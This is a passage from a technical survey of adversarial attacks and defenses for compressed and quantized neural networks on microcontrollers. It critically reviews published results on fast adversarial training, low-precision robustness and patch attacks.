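Both zeros came from methods that move every input value to the edge of the budget: FGSM from the original image, and a step of 16/255 from a random start. With a random start, a step of 8/255 moves half of the values to the edge and the rest, on average, halfway there, so the mean change is 6/255. A step of 10/255 raises the mean to about 6.9/255. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts help because they shorten the perturbation. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over a shorter distance. The same paper found that random starts stop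 working at larger budgets. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 they only postponed the failure, from about the 20th epoch (pass through the training data) to the 70th.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the single-step attack used in training, but it loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch.

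For example, suppose the loss is low at the original image, peaks at a change of 4/255 and is low again at 8/255. FGSM follows the upward slope at the original image and jumps the full 8/255, past the peak. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak after two steps and stays near it. Training on FGSM examples favors this shape because the loss on those examples is low, so the training itself produces gradient masking.

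In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved a copy every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. There was little sign of this collapse in the training loss. A weaker, three-step PGD test would also have been misleading, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

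Pan also tracked a running average of the weights, which many training programs already keep. After each batch, the average moves 0.05% of the way toward the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. The averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan proposes testing the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch and resetting the weights to the average if accuracy drops more than eight points below its best. He tried this on a stronger single-step method, which collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four with them. The four runs with resets averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

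Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%, so they don't show that the method is safe. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final network had 7.9% robust accuracy. Resetting also fails with plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually loses its robustness too.

Other fixes change the random noise, vary the step size or penalize the network for irregular gradients; *SORA* (2026), a paper on another single-step method, groups them along these lines. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 training methods using the same network (ResNet-18), 100 epochs and no extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

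| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| NuAT (single-step) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |

LIET takes 37% of the time PGD takes and loses half a percentage point of robust accuracy. Plain FGSM scores above zero here, probably because the benchmark keeps the copy of the model that did best against PGD on held-out images, which would come from before a collapse. All the methods in the table use weight averaging. Without it, PGD training reaches only 44.3%, so comparing the single-step methods with that version would make them look better than PGD.

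A method that does well on CIFAR-10 may do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.4%, while LIET reached 26.6% and PGD 26.9%. Pan helped develop LIET, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison. Repeating it on microcontroller-sized networks would be even more useful, because every CIFAR result here comes from a full-width ResNet-18.

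### Compressing first and fine-tuning adversarially

Another way to save time is to train on PGD examples for fewer epochs. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) at the University of Copenhagen took this approach in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (first released as *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Compressed NNs*). They trained networks in the ordinary way, compressed them, and then trained them on PGD examples for only three epochs. They compressed each network either by quantizing it to int8 after training or by removing filters, usually the 80% with the smallest weights.

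They compared the results with uncompressed networks that had 20 epochs of adversarial training. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent at ε = 8/255:

| Data and network | Full adversarial training | Int8, then fine-tuned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8-layer CNN | 87.9 / 82.5 | 84.9 / 79.4 | 83.9 / 76.7 | 20-step PGD |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.8 / 57.9 | 84.2 / 60.0 | 82.6 / 56.6 (half pruned) | 20-step PGD |
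| MNIST, WideResNet-50 | 99.4 / 92.2 | 99.1 / 92.4 | 98.9 / 91.8 | Two AutoAttack parts |
| Fashion-MNIST, WideResNet-50 | 85.8 / 9.4 | 85.7 / 11.3 | 83.1 / 9.6 | Two AutoAttack parts |
| SVHN, WideResNet-50 | 89.5 / 38.4 | 90.9 / 38.8 | 88.3 / 35.5 | Two AutoAttack parts |

(Fashion-MNIST consists of small gray images of clothing.)

Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning raised the int8 ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.1% to 60.0%. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes and fine-tuning an uncompressed network about 14. Thorsteinsson and colleagues estimate about 10 minutes for a compressed one. Most of the saving therefore comes from running three epochs instead of 20, and only a few minutes come from compression. The ordinary training beforehand would add roughly 6 minutes (118 / 21), since 20-step PGD needs 20 passes to create each attack and one more to train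 on it. The whole procedure would then take about 16 minutes.

The comparison is weaker than it appears in the table because the fully trained networks were not very robust. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained WideResNet-50 had 20.0% robust accuracy in one of the paper's tables and 15.9% in another, whereas Pan and Yao's much smaller ResNet-18 reached 50.5% under the full AutoAttack. Coming within a few points of a poorly trained network doesn't show that a method matches good adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, full training produced almost no robustness, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues call the training on those datasets suboptimal.

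The PGD results, by contrast, look too good. After 20 epochs, the ResNet-18 scored 57.9% under 20-step PGD, which is higher than any of the methods above reached after 100 epochs in Pan and Yao's benchmark. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was 82.5% in the PGD test and 9.4% in the AutoAttack test. Those tests used different networks, but a gap of 73 points suggests that the PGD test was too weak. The AutoAttack tests also left out two of its four attacks, which matters particularly for quantized networks. One of the two was Square, which uses no gradients and can therefore expose gradient masking.

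Customizing a robust model for a new site can remove most of its robustness. When Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained int8 ResNet-18 on ordinary images, its clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 90.8%, but its robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 4.0%.

### Running the attack in 8-bit floating point

A developer can also keep all the PGD steps and make each one faster. Recent GPUs handle 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) about twice as fast as 16-bit ones (FP16). FP8 values, unlike int8 values, are closer together near zero, but FP8 still can't represent many of the tiny gradients in training. It rounds them to zero, so the attack loses the information it needs to choose a direction.

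Ganesan (2024), in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, describes a way around this called EMPATIC. It groups similar training images and processes each group together. One image in the group serves as the base, and the program represents the others by their differences from it. A convolution is linear, so for weights W, a base x₀ and another input x,

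Wx = Wx₀ + W(x − x₀)

The program computes Wx₀ in FP16 and the rest, which is most of the computation, in FP8. Suppose two corresponding values are 0.500 and 0.503. The FP8 format that EMPATIC uses for gradients has no value between 0.5 and 0.625, so it would round both to 0.5. If the program instead multiplies the difference, 0.003, by 64, it gets 0.192, which FP8 rounds to 0.1875. Dividing by 64 and adding the base gives 0.50293, an error of 0.00007.

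EMPATIC uses this method for the input gradients that the attack needs. It also runs the forward pass in FP8 but keeps the weight gradients at higher precision. Ganesan used it to train three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD, then tested them with AutoAttack. Clean and robust accuracy were comparable to FP16 training, while plain FP8 training did worse on both.

The speed gain is still hypothetical because Ganesan had no GPU with FP8 support. He emulated FP8 to measure accuracy. To estimate speed, he used FP16 in place of FP8 and 32-bit numbers in place of FP16. Compared with ordinary 32-bit training, this version was 1.1 to 2.1 times faster, but simply training in FP16 was 1.7 to 2.7 times faster. The chapter gives no energy measurements for EMPATIC.

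Speeding up each attack step also helps less when training uses fewer steps. With ten-step PGD, the attack accounts for ten of every 11 pairs of passes, so doubling its speed would make training about 1.8 times faster. With single-step training, the same improvement would make it only 1.3 times faster.

### Could a microcontroller train adversarially?

Training on the device would let a sensor adapt to its surroundings without sending data away, but memory is a serious obstacle. Lin and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 needed 6.9 times as much memory for training as for inference. If the same ratio held for the MLPerf Tiny networks, training would take about 255 kB for keyword spotting, 476 kB for image classification and 2.3 MB for person detection. The largest microcontroller in the MicroNets comparison has 512 KB of SRAM.

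Lin and colleagues also describe a system that fine-tunes a vision network within 256 KB of memory. It updates only selected layers and parts of layers, so it can discard most activations and stop the backward pass early.

Generating attacks would add little to peak memory. Computing an input gradient through a convolutional layer requires the layer's weights but not its stored activations. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, requires only one bit per value to record whether it was positive. In the w = 2 ResNet from the pruning experiments, the main convolutions produce about 70,000 values per image. Storing them as 32-bit numbers takes about 279 kB, while storing one bit for each takes under 9 kB. The attack also finishes before the weight update begins, so both can use the same region of SRAM.

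The extra computation is the greater problem, especially for a system that saves work by updating only the last few layers. Its ordinary training might take little more computation than one inference per image. Each step of an attack has to compute the gradient through every layer back to the image, whichever layers the system updates, so seven steps would add the equivalent of 14 inferences per image.

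If a device uses 3 mJ and 100 ms per inference, as in the battery example, and each image takes 17 inferences per epoch, three epochs of seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would use 150,000 × 17 × 3 mJ = 7,650 J, which is more than three coin cells hold, and take three days of continuous computation. The images would take up 154 MB, and an empty 1 MB flash could hold only 341. Three epochs on 300 images would be more realistic, at 46 J and about 26 minutes, but the device would also need correct labels for those images. These figures are optimistic because training usually needs higher precision than int8 inference.

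As of October 2026, no one appears to have reported an experiment in which a microcontroller generated adversarial examples and trained on them. For most products, it would be simpler to train a new model elsewhere and send it to the device as an update.

### One training run and ten thousand batteries

Faster adversarial training saves a meaningful share of total energy only if few devices will use the model. If the GPU in Pan and Yao's benchmark draws 300 W, PGD training uses 7,027 s × 300 W = 2.1 MJ (about 0.6 kWh) and LIET uses 0.8 MJ. At 3 mJ per inference and one inference every ten seconds, a sensor uses about 47 kJ on inference over five years. Inference on 45 such sensors therefore uses about as much energy as the PGD training run, and inference on 10,000 uses 473 MJ.

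For the larger fleet, choosing LIET over PGD saves 1.3 MJ, or 0.3% of the energy used for inference. If the resulting network were slightly less robust and the developer widened it to compensate, a 0.3% increase in energy per inference would cancel the saving. A filter that doubled the work per input would add 473 MJ, enough for more than 200 PGD training runs.

Developers usually train a model more than once, however. Trying 50 combinations of network width, pruning level and perturbation budget would take 98 hours of GPU time with PGD and 36 with LIET. A developer could use LIET to narrow down the choices and then train the final network with PGD.

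## Training low-precision networks to resist attack

Training usually produces floating-point weights, which the developer then has to round for the chip. Int8 gives each weight 256 levels. Weights of two to four bits need only a quarter to half as much flash, but each has only 4 to 16 levels, so rounding can change it a lot. Several groups have tried to train networks that resist attack at this precision, and some claim that low precision itself makes a network harder to attack.

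### How a small change grows from layer to layer

An attacker can change the image only slightly, but the network's layers can enlarge that change. If each of eight layers enlarges it by a factor of 1.3, the change grows by a factor of 1.3⁸, or about 8.2. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9 instead, it shrinks to less than half its original size.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, this is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. It is often lower, because consecutive layers may not stretch the same direction most.

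Rounding a layer's outputs cancels small changes but can amplify larger ones, so it can make an attack worse if the attack's changes grow from layer to layer. Suppose a layer's outputs range from 0 to 6 and are stored in three bits, which gives eight levels about 0.86 apart. An output of 1.20 rounds to 0.86, and still does if an attack raises it by 0.05. If earlier layers have enlarged that change 8.2 times, to 0.41, the output becomes 1.61 and rounds to 1.71. Rounding has then roughly doubled the change, from 0.41 to 0.86.

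Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, looked for this effect in a trained network. They compared the first layer's outputs for 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding brought the two closer together when ε was small but pushed them further apart once ε exceeded 3/255. The gap widened in later layers, more so with fewer bits.

### A penalty on stretching

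Defensive Quantization tries to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

L + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over all the weight matrices, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Suppose W stretches one direction by a factor of 1.3 and shrinks another by a factor of 0.8. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are then 1.69 and 0.64, and the penalty is proportional to 0.69² + 0.36² ≈ 0.61. The penalty pushes both factors toward 1. It applies only during training, so it adds no computation to the finished network.

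Lin, Gan and Han tested it on a large Wide ResNet with between one and five bits for the activations. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, in percent, with β = 0.001:

| Activation bits | Ordinary training | Defensive Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8 / 39.3 | 95.9 / 49.1 |
| 5 | 94.7 / 30.2 | 95.8 / 51.8 |
| 4 | 93.9 / 19.0 | 95.8 / 49.8 |
| 3 | 92.8 / 14.1 | 95.6 / 51.3 |
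| 2 | 84.9 / 8.5 | 95.6 / 50.4 |
| 1 | 42.0 / 9.0 | 95.8 / 51.3 |

With ordinary training, reducing precision to five bits lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on clean images and 9 points under FGSM attack, so a test on clean images alone would not have shown the loss of robustness. The penalty removed the gap, but FGSM is a weak attack. Under PGD with the same perturbation budget, a 1-bit network trained with the penalty scored only 4%. Adding the penalty to PGD adversarial training was more effective, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

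The perturbation is already large when it enters the network, so preventing growth isn't enough. A change of 8/255 in each of an image's 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. A network that never enlarged a change could still shift its class scores by that much. The penalty doesn't fully prevent growth either. In a 3×3 convolution, each input value enters up to nine overlapping windows, so the layer can enlarge a change by a factor of up to three even if no singular value of W exceeds 1.

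Two later groups had trouble repeating the results. Song, Fallon and Li got worse results than the original paper reported and found that the penalty took too much computation in deep, wide networks (*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, 2020). Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind could not reproduce the method on other datasets and attacks (*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, 2023).

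### Adversarially trained networks with three-bit weights

Song and colleagues rounded the weights instead of the activations. If rounding changes a layer's weights by ΔW and an attack changes its input by Δx, the layer's output changes by

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

Adversarial training reduces the harm done by the first term but does not affect the second, which is present even without an attack. The third is usually much smaller.

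They trained a wide ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and then rounded its weights to three bits. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, in percent:

| Training | Full precision | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 / 2.2 | 47.9 / 11.1 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 / 66.8 | 19.8 / 17.9 |
| Feedback learning | 93.8 / 4.0 | 90.1 / 5.9 |
| Feedback learning with a nonlinear mapping | 93.8 / 89.5 | 92.2 / 86.9 |

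After rounding, the adversarially trained network performed not far above chance and was less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network. Its clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.4% to 42.7%.

To repair this, Song and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with feedback learning, a method from their earlier work. It measures how far the training examples lie from the network's decision boundaries, then generates new examples that push the boundaries away. Rounding shifts the boundaries, and a wider margin leaves room for the shift. Retraining preserved clean accuracy well, with a drop of less than four points at three bits, but it did almost nothing against PGD.

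The high PGD scores in the last row come from the nonlinear mapping, which applies a logarithmic curve to the weights of the last few layers. Song and colleagues call this effect gradient masking, and their other results support that description. The 3-bit version scored 90.7% against strong FGSM examples built with full knowledge of the network but only 51.7% against strong examples built on a different network, although an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. The retraining recovers accuracy lost to rounding, but there is no good evidence that it recovers robustness.

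Three-bit quantization is also a harsh test. For weights between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.29 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.14. The largest error in int8 is about 0.004, so ordinary int8 conversion after adversarial training should do much less damage.

### A ternary network for microcontrollers

A group from the University of Glasgow and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics designed a low-precision network for microcontrollers. Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, and Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025) tested it further in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. The network has six convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 998,824 parameters, which take up about 4 MB in floating point.

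The network uses stochastic ternary quantization. A ternary weight can be −1, 0 or 1, usually multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Rounding every weight at once would badly damage the network, so training first rounds only some and leaves the rest in full precision. It picks which weights to round at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the rounding error. A weight of 0.95 is 0.05 from its nearest level, and a weight of 0.6 is 0.4 away, so training is eight times as likely to round the first. The rounded share grows until it can cover the whole network, and training adjusts the weights still in full precision to compensate for the rounding errors.

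The group trained the network with QKeras, a library that lets developers set a separate precision for the weights, biases and activations of each layer. The finished network takes 410 KB. A version with one bit per weight takes 140 KB, so the finished network averages about 2.9 bits per weight. Storing a ternary value takes two bits, which suggests that some layers have higher precision.

The 410 KB figure is an estimate from a QKeras tool. Neither paper reports running the network on a board, so there are no measured figures for working memory, speed or energy. The 2025 paper's target board has 1 MB of flash and 564 KiB of SRAM. Standard int8 software would store each ternary weight in a whole byte, and by the group's count the 8-bit version takes 1,124 KB, which is too large for the flash. The saving therefore depends on software that can unpack ternary weights as it runs. The MLPerf Tiny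 models used for comparison are much smaller, at 96 KB for the ResNet and 52.5 KB for the DS-CNN.

### Attacks on the ternary network

The 2023 paper reports these accuracies, in percent:

| Data | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MLPerf Tiny ResNet | 85.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ternary | 80.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 73.6 | 83.8 |
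| Speech Commands | MLPerf Tiny DS-CNN | 89.1 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Speech Commands | Ternary | 94.8 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 95.4 |

(Square changes random square regions and keeps the changes that help. Boundary searches along the edge between two classes, using only the network's final decisions.)

These figures are hard to believe because, on CIFAR-10, the ternary network was more accurate under three of the four attacks than under no attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a real attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images. The attack tests used only 100 CIFAR-10 images, which may explain part of the rise.

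The budgets are a bigger problem. Square could change each value by up to 0.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn every image the same uniform gray, which would reduce any classifier's accuracy to about 10%, so the 73.6% would mean that the search failed. But the 2025 paper describes converting images to gray values from −128 to 127, and on that scale a change of 0.6 is less than one brightness step. In either case, the result is not good evidence of robustness.

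For FGSM and PGD, the limit of 0.6 applied to the total change over the whole image. That averages less than 0.001 per pixel over 1,024 gray pixels with values between 0 and 1. The DS-CNN results look odd too, because four very different attacks all brought its accuracy to about 15%. There may have been a fault in how the attacked audio reached the network.

Zakariyya and colleagues used the full test sets, and the CIFAR-10 result reversed. The MLPerf Tiny ResNet generally did better, both on clean images and under attack. On Speech Commands, the ternary network still did better than the DS-CNN against most attacks. Some of the new attacks were still weak. Square was limited to 10 iterations in the main comparison but allowed 10,000 in a separate test in the same paper. In a comparison across budgets, PGD took seven steps of 2/255. Starting from the original image, it could change a pixel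 value by at most 14/255, so the tests labeled 16/255 and 32/255 were probably the same.

That comparison was with Quanos, an earlier method that chooses each layer's precision according to its sensitivity to adversarial noise. The ternary network beat Quanos, but so did the group's own floating-point network, which has no defense. The difference therefore can't be credited to ternary weights.

Training problems also complicate the comparisons between precisions. In 2025 the floating-point network reached 75.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its 8-bit version reached only 33.8%. Eight-bit quantization normally lowers accuracy by far less than 41 points, so the 8-bit network probably trained badly. The ternary network reached 80.6%, well above the 8-bit result but below the MLPerf Tiny target of 85%.

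Zakariyya and colleagues also applied their method to MobileNetV2 and report 85.2% clean accuracy in 102 KB, compared with 88.6% in 8,796 KB for the original. These sizes are inconsistent if both networks have the same number of weights, because cutting every weight from 32 bits to one would still leave 275 KB. The team has not yet tested the smaller version against attacks.

### Random rounding and the attacker's gradient

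Rounding is flat except where it jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack on a quantized network needs a substitute. Lin, Gan and Han used a straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. They also ran transfer attacks, using adversarial examples generated on a separately trained VGG-16.

Random rounding raises a separate difficulty because the gradient from one run of the network may point the wrong way for the next. An attacker can average the gradients from many runs. Farkya and colleagues built a ResNet-18 that randomly rounds the input image and the features before the final classifier to 4 bits, and they let the attacker average gradients in this way. At a very large PGD budget of ε = 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1% when the attacker used one random draw and 24.8% with 16. Clean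 accuracy also differed between the two tests, so the number of draws may not be the only cause. Running a network 16 times per image would shorten the coin cell's life in the earlier example from 94 days to about six.

The Glasgow network seems to use randomness only during training. If the finished weights are fixed, a single gradient is enough, and averaging several would change nothing. If the quantizer stayed random during testing, the attacks were too weak, because the settings in both papers include no averaging. The papers also don't explain how FGSM and PGD obtained gradients through the ternary rounding. It would help to publish results for attacks transferred from the floating-point version, and for the Square attack with thousands of iterations on a clearly stated pixel scale.

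### Does QKeras already penalize sensitivity?

Both Glasgow papers explain the claimed robustness with what they call a theorem, that QKeras applies Jacobian regularization to every layer and that this makes the network more robust.

The Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives. Each entry, ∂zₖ/∂x_d, tells how fast output k changes when input value d changes. Jacobian regularization adds the sum of their squares to the training loss:

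L + λ Σₖ Σ_d (∂zₖ/∂x_d)²

If a network has two inputs and two outputs, with derivatives 3 and −1 for the first output and 0 and 2 for the second, the sum of their squares is 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14. Training adjusts the weights to classify well while keeping this sum low. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of these derivatives, so smaller derivatives mean smaller changes.

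The proof starts from the derivative of each layer's output with respect to its input. QKeras computes these derivatives during backpropagation, from which the papers conclude that it applies Jacobian regularization. This doesn't follow, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives together to calculate how each weight affects the loss. Training makes them smaller only if smaller derivatives reduce the loss.

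A network with two weights shows how Jacobian regularization differs from ordinary training. Its output is z = w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3, x = 1 and a correct output of 6. Ordinary training computes both layers' derivatives but changes neither weight, because the prediction is exactly right and the squared error is zero. The output still changes six times as fast as the input. Jacobian regularization adds λ(w₁w₂)² to the loss. With λ = 0.01, the gradient of this term for w₁ is 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 3² = 0.36, so training reduces w₁ even though the prediction is already correct.

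The argument would also apply to practically every neural network, since practically all of them train with backpropagation, including the MLPerf Tiny models and the group's own floating-point network. Yet both papers describe the floating-point network as lacking Jacobian regularization and therefore vulnerable. The rest of the proof, that a small Jacobian limits the effect of a perturbation, is reasonable, but it doesn't show that QKeras produces a small Jacobian.

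The papers' other explanation, that rounding adds noise during training, is more promising. In the two-weight network, adding random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the input raises the average squared error by σ²(w₁w₂)², which is exactly a Jacobian penalty with λ = σ². Rounding errors could have a similar effect, although they are not independent random noise. Comparing the average Jacobians of the ternary network and its floating-point version would show whether they do.

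Experiments with random noise suggest that quantization alone has little effect on robustness. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared quantization-aware training with training that adds noise. Quantization alone gave modest robustness to noise. Adding noise during training raised the robustness scores from 0.15–0.49 to 2.6–3.0, and combining it with quantization brought no further gain. Random noise is also much easier to resist than an attack, because it rarely points in the most damaging direction.

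### Adversarial training with simulated rounding

A more direct approach is to simulate rounding during adversarial training, so that the weights adapt to both rounding and attacks. The 8-bit ATMC results on pruned networks came from this kind of joint training. Song and colleagues report that adding quantization-aware training to adversarial training made their results even worse, but they give no numbers.

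Lin, Gan and Han had more success with a ResNet-18, which they trained on PGD examples with 2-bit activations. Its accuracy was 48.9% under PGD and 79.0% on clean data, compared with 50.5% and 83.5% for a full-precision version. The two groups may disagree because rounding activations is a different problem from rounding weights.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) compared rounding during adversarial training with rounding afterward. Rounding during training gave 71.8% clean accuracy and 68.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03. Rounding afterward gave 65.3% and 62.9%, and the full-precision network reached 78.3% and 74.5%.

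The order is plausible, but the accuracies under attack are probably too high. PGD lowered the accuracy of these adversarially trained networks by less than four points, whereas the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark lost 32 points under the stronger AutoAttack. In the same experiment, a network with quantization-aware training and no adversarial training scored 52.6% under PGD, while its full-precision version scored 3.2%. Simulated rounding probably made the attack's gradients less useful.

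### Patches that survive rounding

An attacker can also replace a small patch of an image with any pixel values, ignoring the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. A 6×6 patch covers only 3.5% of a 32×32 image. Guesmi and colleagues built such patches on a full-precision ResNet-56 and tried them on quantized versions. The patches succeeded 86.4% of the time at full precision, 83.2% at eight bits and 73.1% at two. On VGG-16, the success rate of a second type of patch fell from 95.7% to 48.9% at two bits. Quantization weakens some patches, but not enough to serve as a defense.

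Their own defense, QADT-R, combines patch training with changing precision. At each training step it randomly sets the weights and activations to 32, 8, 5, 4 or 2 bits. It builds patches on the network at simulated low precision and trains the network to classify the patched images correctly. It also adds noise to some of the training gradients to reduce the network's reliance on patterns that an attacker could exploit at every precision.

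The table gives results for 8-bit ResNets on CIFAR-10, in percent. PBAT is ordinary adversarial training on patches, and DWQ changes precision at random during both training and use:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Success of familiar patches | Success of unfamiliar patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization-aware training only | 87.8 | – | – |
| PBAT | 84.6 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| DWQ | – | 82.4 | 82.6 |
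| QADT-R | 84.3 | 24.2 | 26.7 |

Networks trained with PBAT mostly resisted the patches used in training, while those trained with QADT-R resisted new patches nearly as well. Guesmi and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by less than two points, but here it falls by 3.5. Their results on the effect of precision are also inconsistent. In one table, the attack success rate against QADT-R on CIFAR-10 falls from 28.5% at full precision to 19.3% at two bits, but in another it rises from 24.8% to 31.3%.

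Varying the precision seems worthwhile even for a product that will only run in int8. When Guesmi and colleagues omitted this variation, patches succeeded against the 8-bit network 31.9% of the time instead of 26.5%. Building the patches at simulated low precision mattered more, since omitting that step raised the success rate to 36.8%.

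## Six defenses tested on 8-bit and 16-bit microcontroller models

Costa and Pinto, of the University of Minho, tested ten attacks and six defenses on small networks in the format that TensorFlow Lite Micro runs. Four of the defenses retrain the network, and two filter its input. Much of the other work on low-precision networks uses models too large for a microcontroller, or weights that standard microcontroller software cannot unpack.

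### Three image tasks and ten attacks

Two of the tasks come from MLPerf Tiny. For the third, they rebuilt a published detector of coffee-plant diseases designed for Arm Cortex-M chips. They trained each network in floating point and quantized it afterward, once to 16-bit integers (int16, with 65,536 levels) and once to int8. Accuracy barely changed:

| Task | Network | Input values | Float | Int16 | Int8 |
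|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | ResNet-8 | 3,072 | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Visual Wake Words, person or no person | DS-CNN | 27,648 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Coffee-leaf disease, four classes | DS-CNN | about 150,000 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

A DS-CNN saves computation by filtering each channel separately before mixing the channels. In int8, one coffee image takes about 150 KB, more than the STM32F446RE's entire SRAM.

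The ten attacks cover all three levels of attacker knowledge:

| Attacker sees | Attack | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | PGD | Many small gradient steps within a budget |
| | AutoAttack | Four attacks that adjust their own settings |
| | DeepFool | Treats the nearest class boundary as flat and takes the shortest step across it |
| | C&W (Carlini and Wagner) | Looks for the smallest change that still causes an error |
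| | EAD | C&W with an extra penalty that favors changing fewer values |
| | JSMA | Changes the most influential values one at a time, by a lot |
| Class scores (gray-box) | ZOO | Estimates the gradient from the scores |
| | Square | Adds random squares and keeps those that help |
| Final decision (black-box) | Boundary | Walks along the class boundary toward the original image |
| | GeoDA | Approximates the boundary by a plane and moves at right angles to it |

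Costa and Pinto ran the white-box attacks on the integer models only by transfer from the floating-point version, but they ran the gray-box and black-box attacks both by transfer and directly on the integer models.

The attacks were tuned to push the floating-point network below chance accuracy, and the same settings were then reused in the other tests. This made the allowed changes very small. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, or about one brightness step out of 255, and by at most 0.009 on the coffee images. The usual limit for images is eight steps.

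### Undefended models

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any defense. The second column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per input value in the adversarial examples built on the floating-point network. It is calculated from the reported distortions, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Change, in brightness steps | Float | Int16 | Int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, limiting the largest change, transferred | 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
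| AutoAttack, transferred | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| C&W, limiting the total change, transferred | 0.4 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 0.4 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Boundary, transferred | 0.9 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Boundary, direct | – | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Square, transferred | 3.0 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Square, direct | – | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |

Most of the attacks Costa and Pinto tested transfer poorly from float to integer models, but AutoAttack works almost as well on the int8 version as on the original. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so their conclusion that adversarial examples transfer poorly doesn't mean that integer models are safe.

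The sizes of the changes explain much of the pattern. An int8 image can only hold whole brightness steps, so a change of 0.4 steps often rounds to nothing. But rounding the image can't explain the int16 results, because int16 steps are far too fine to erase such changes. DeepFool, Boundary and the second kind of C&W all search for the smallest change that fools the floating-point network, so their examples end up just across its class boundary. Quantization moves that boundary slightly, which puts many of the examples back on the correct side. AutoAttack aims for the largest error within the budget, which leaves more margin. An attacker who expected an integer model could push DeepFool's examples a little further past the boundary.

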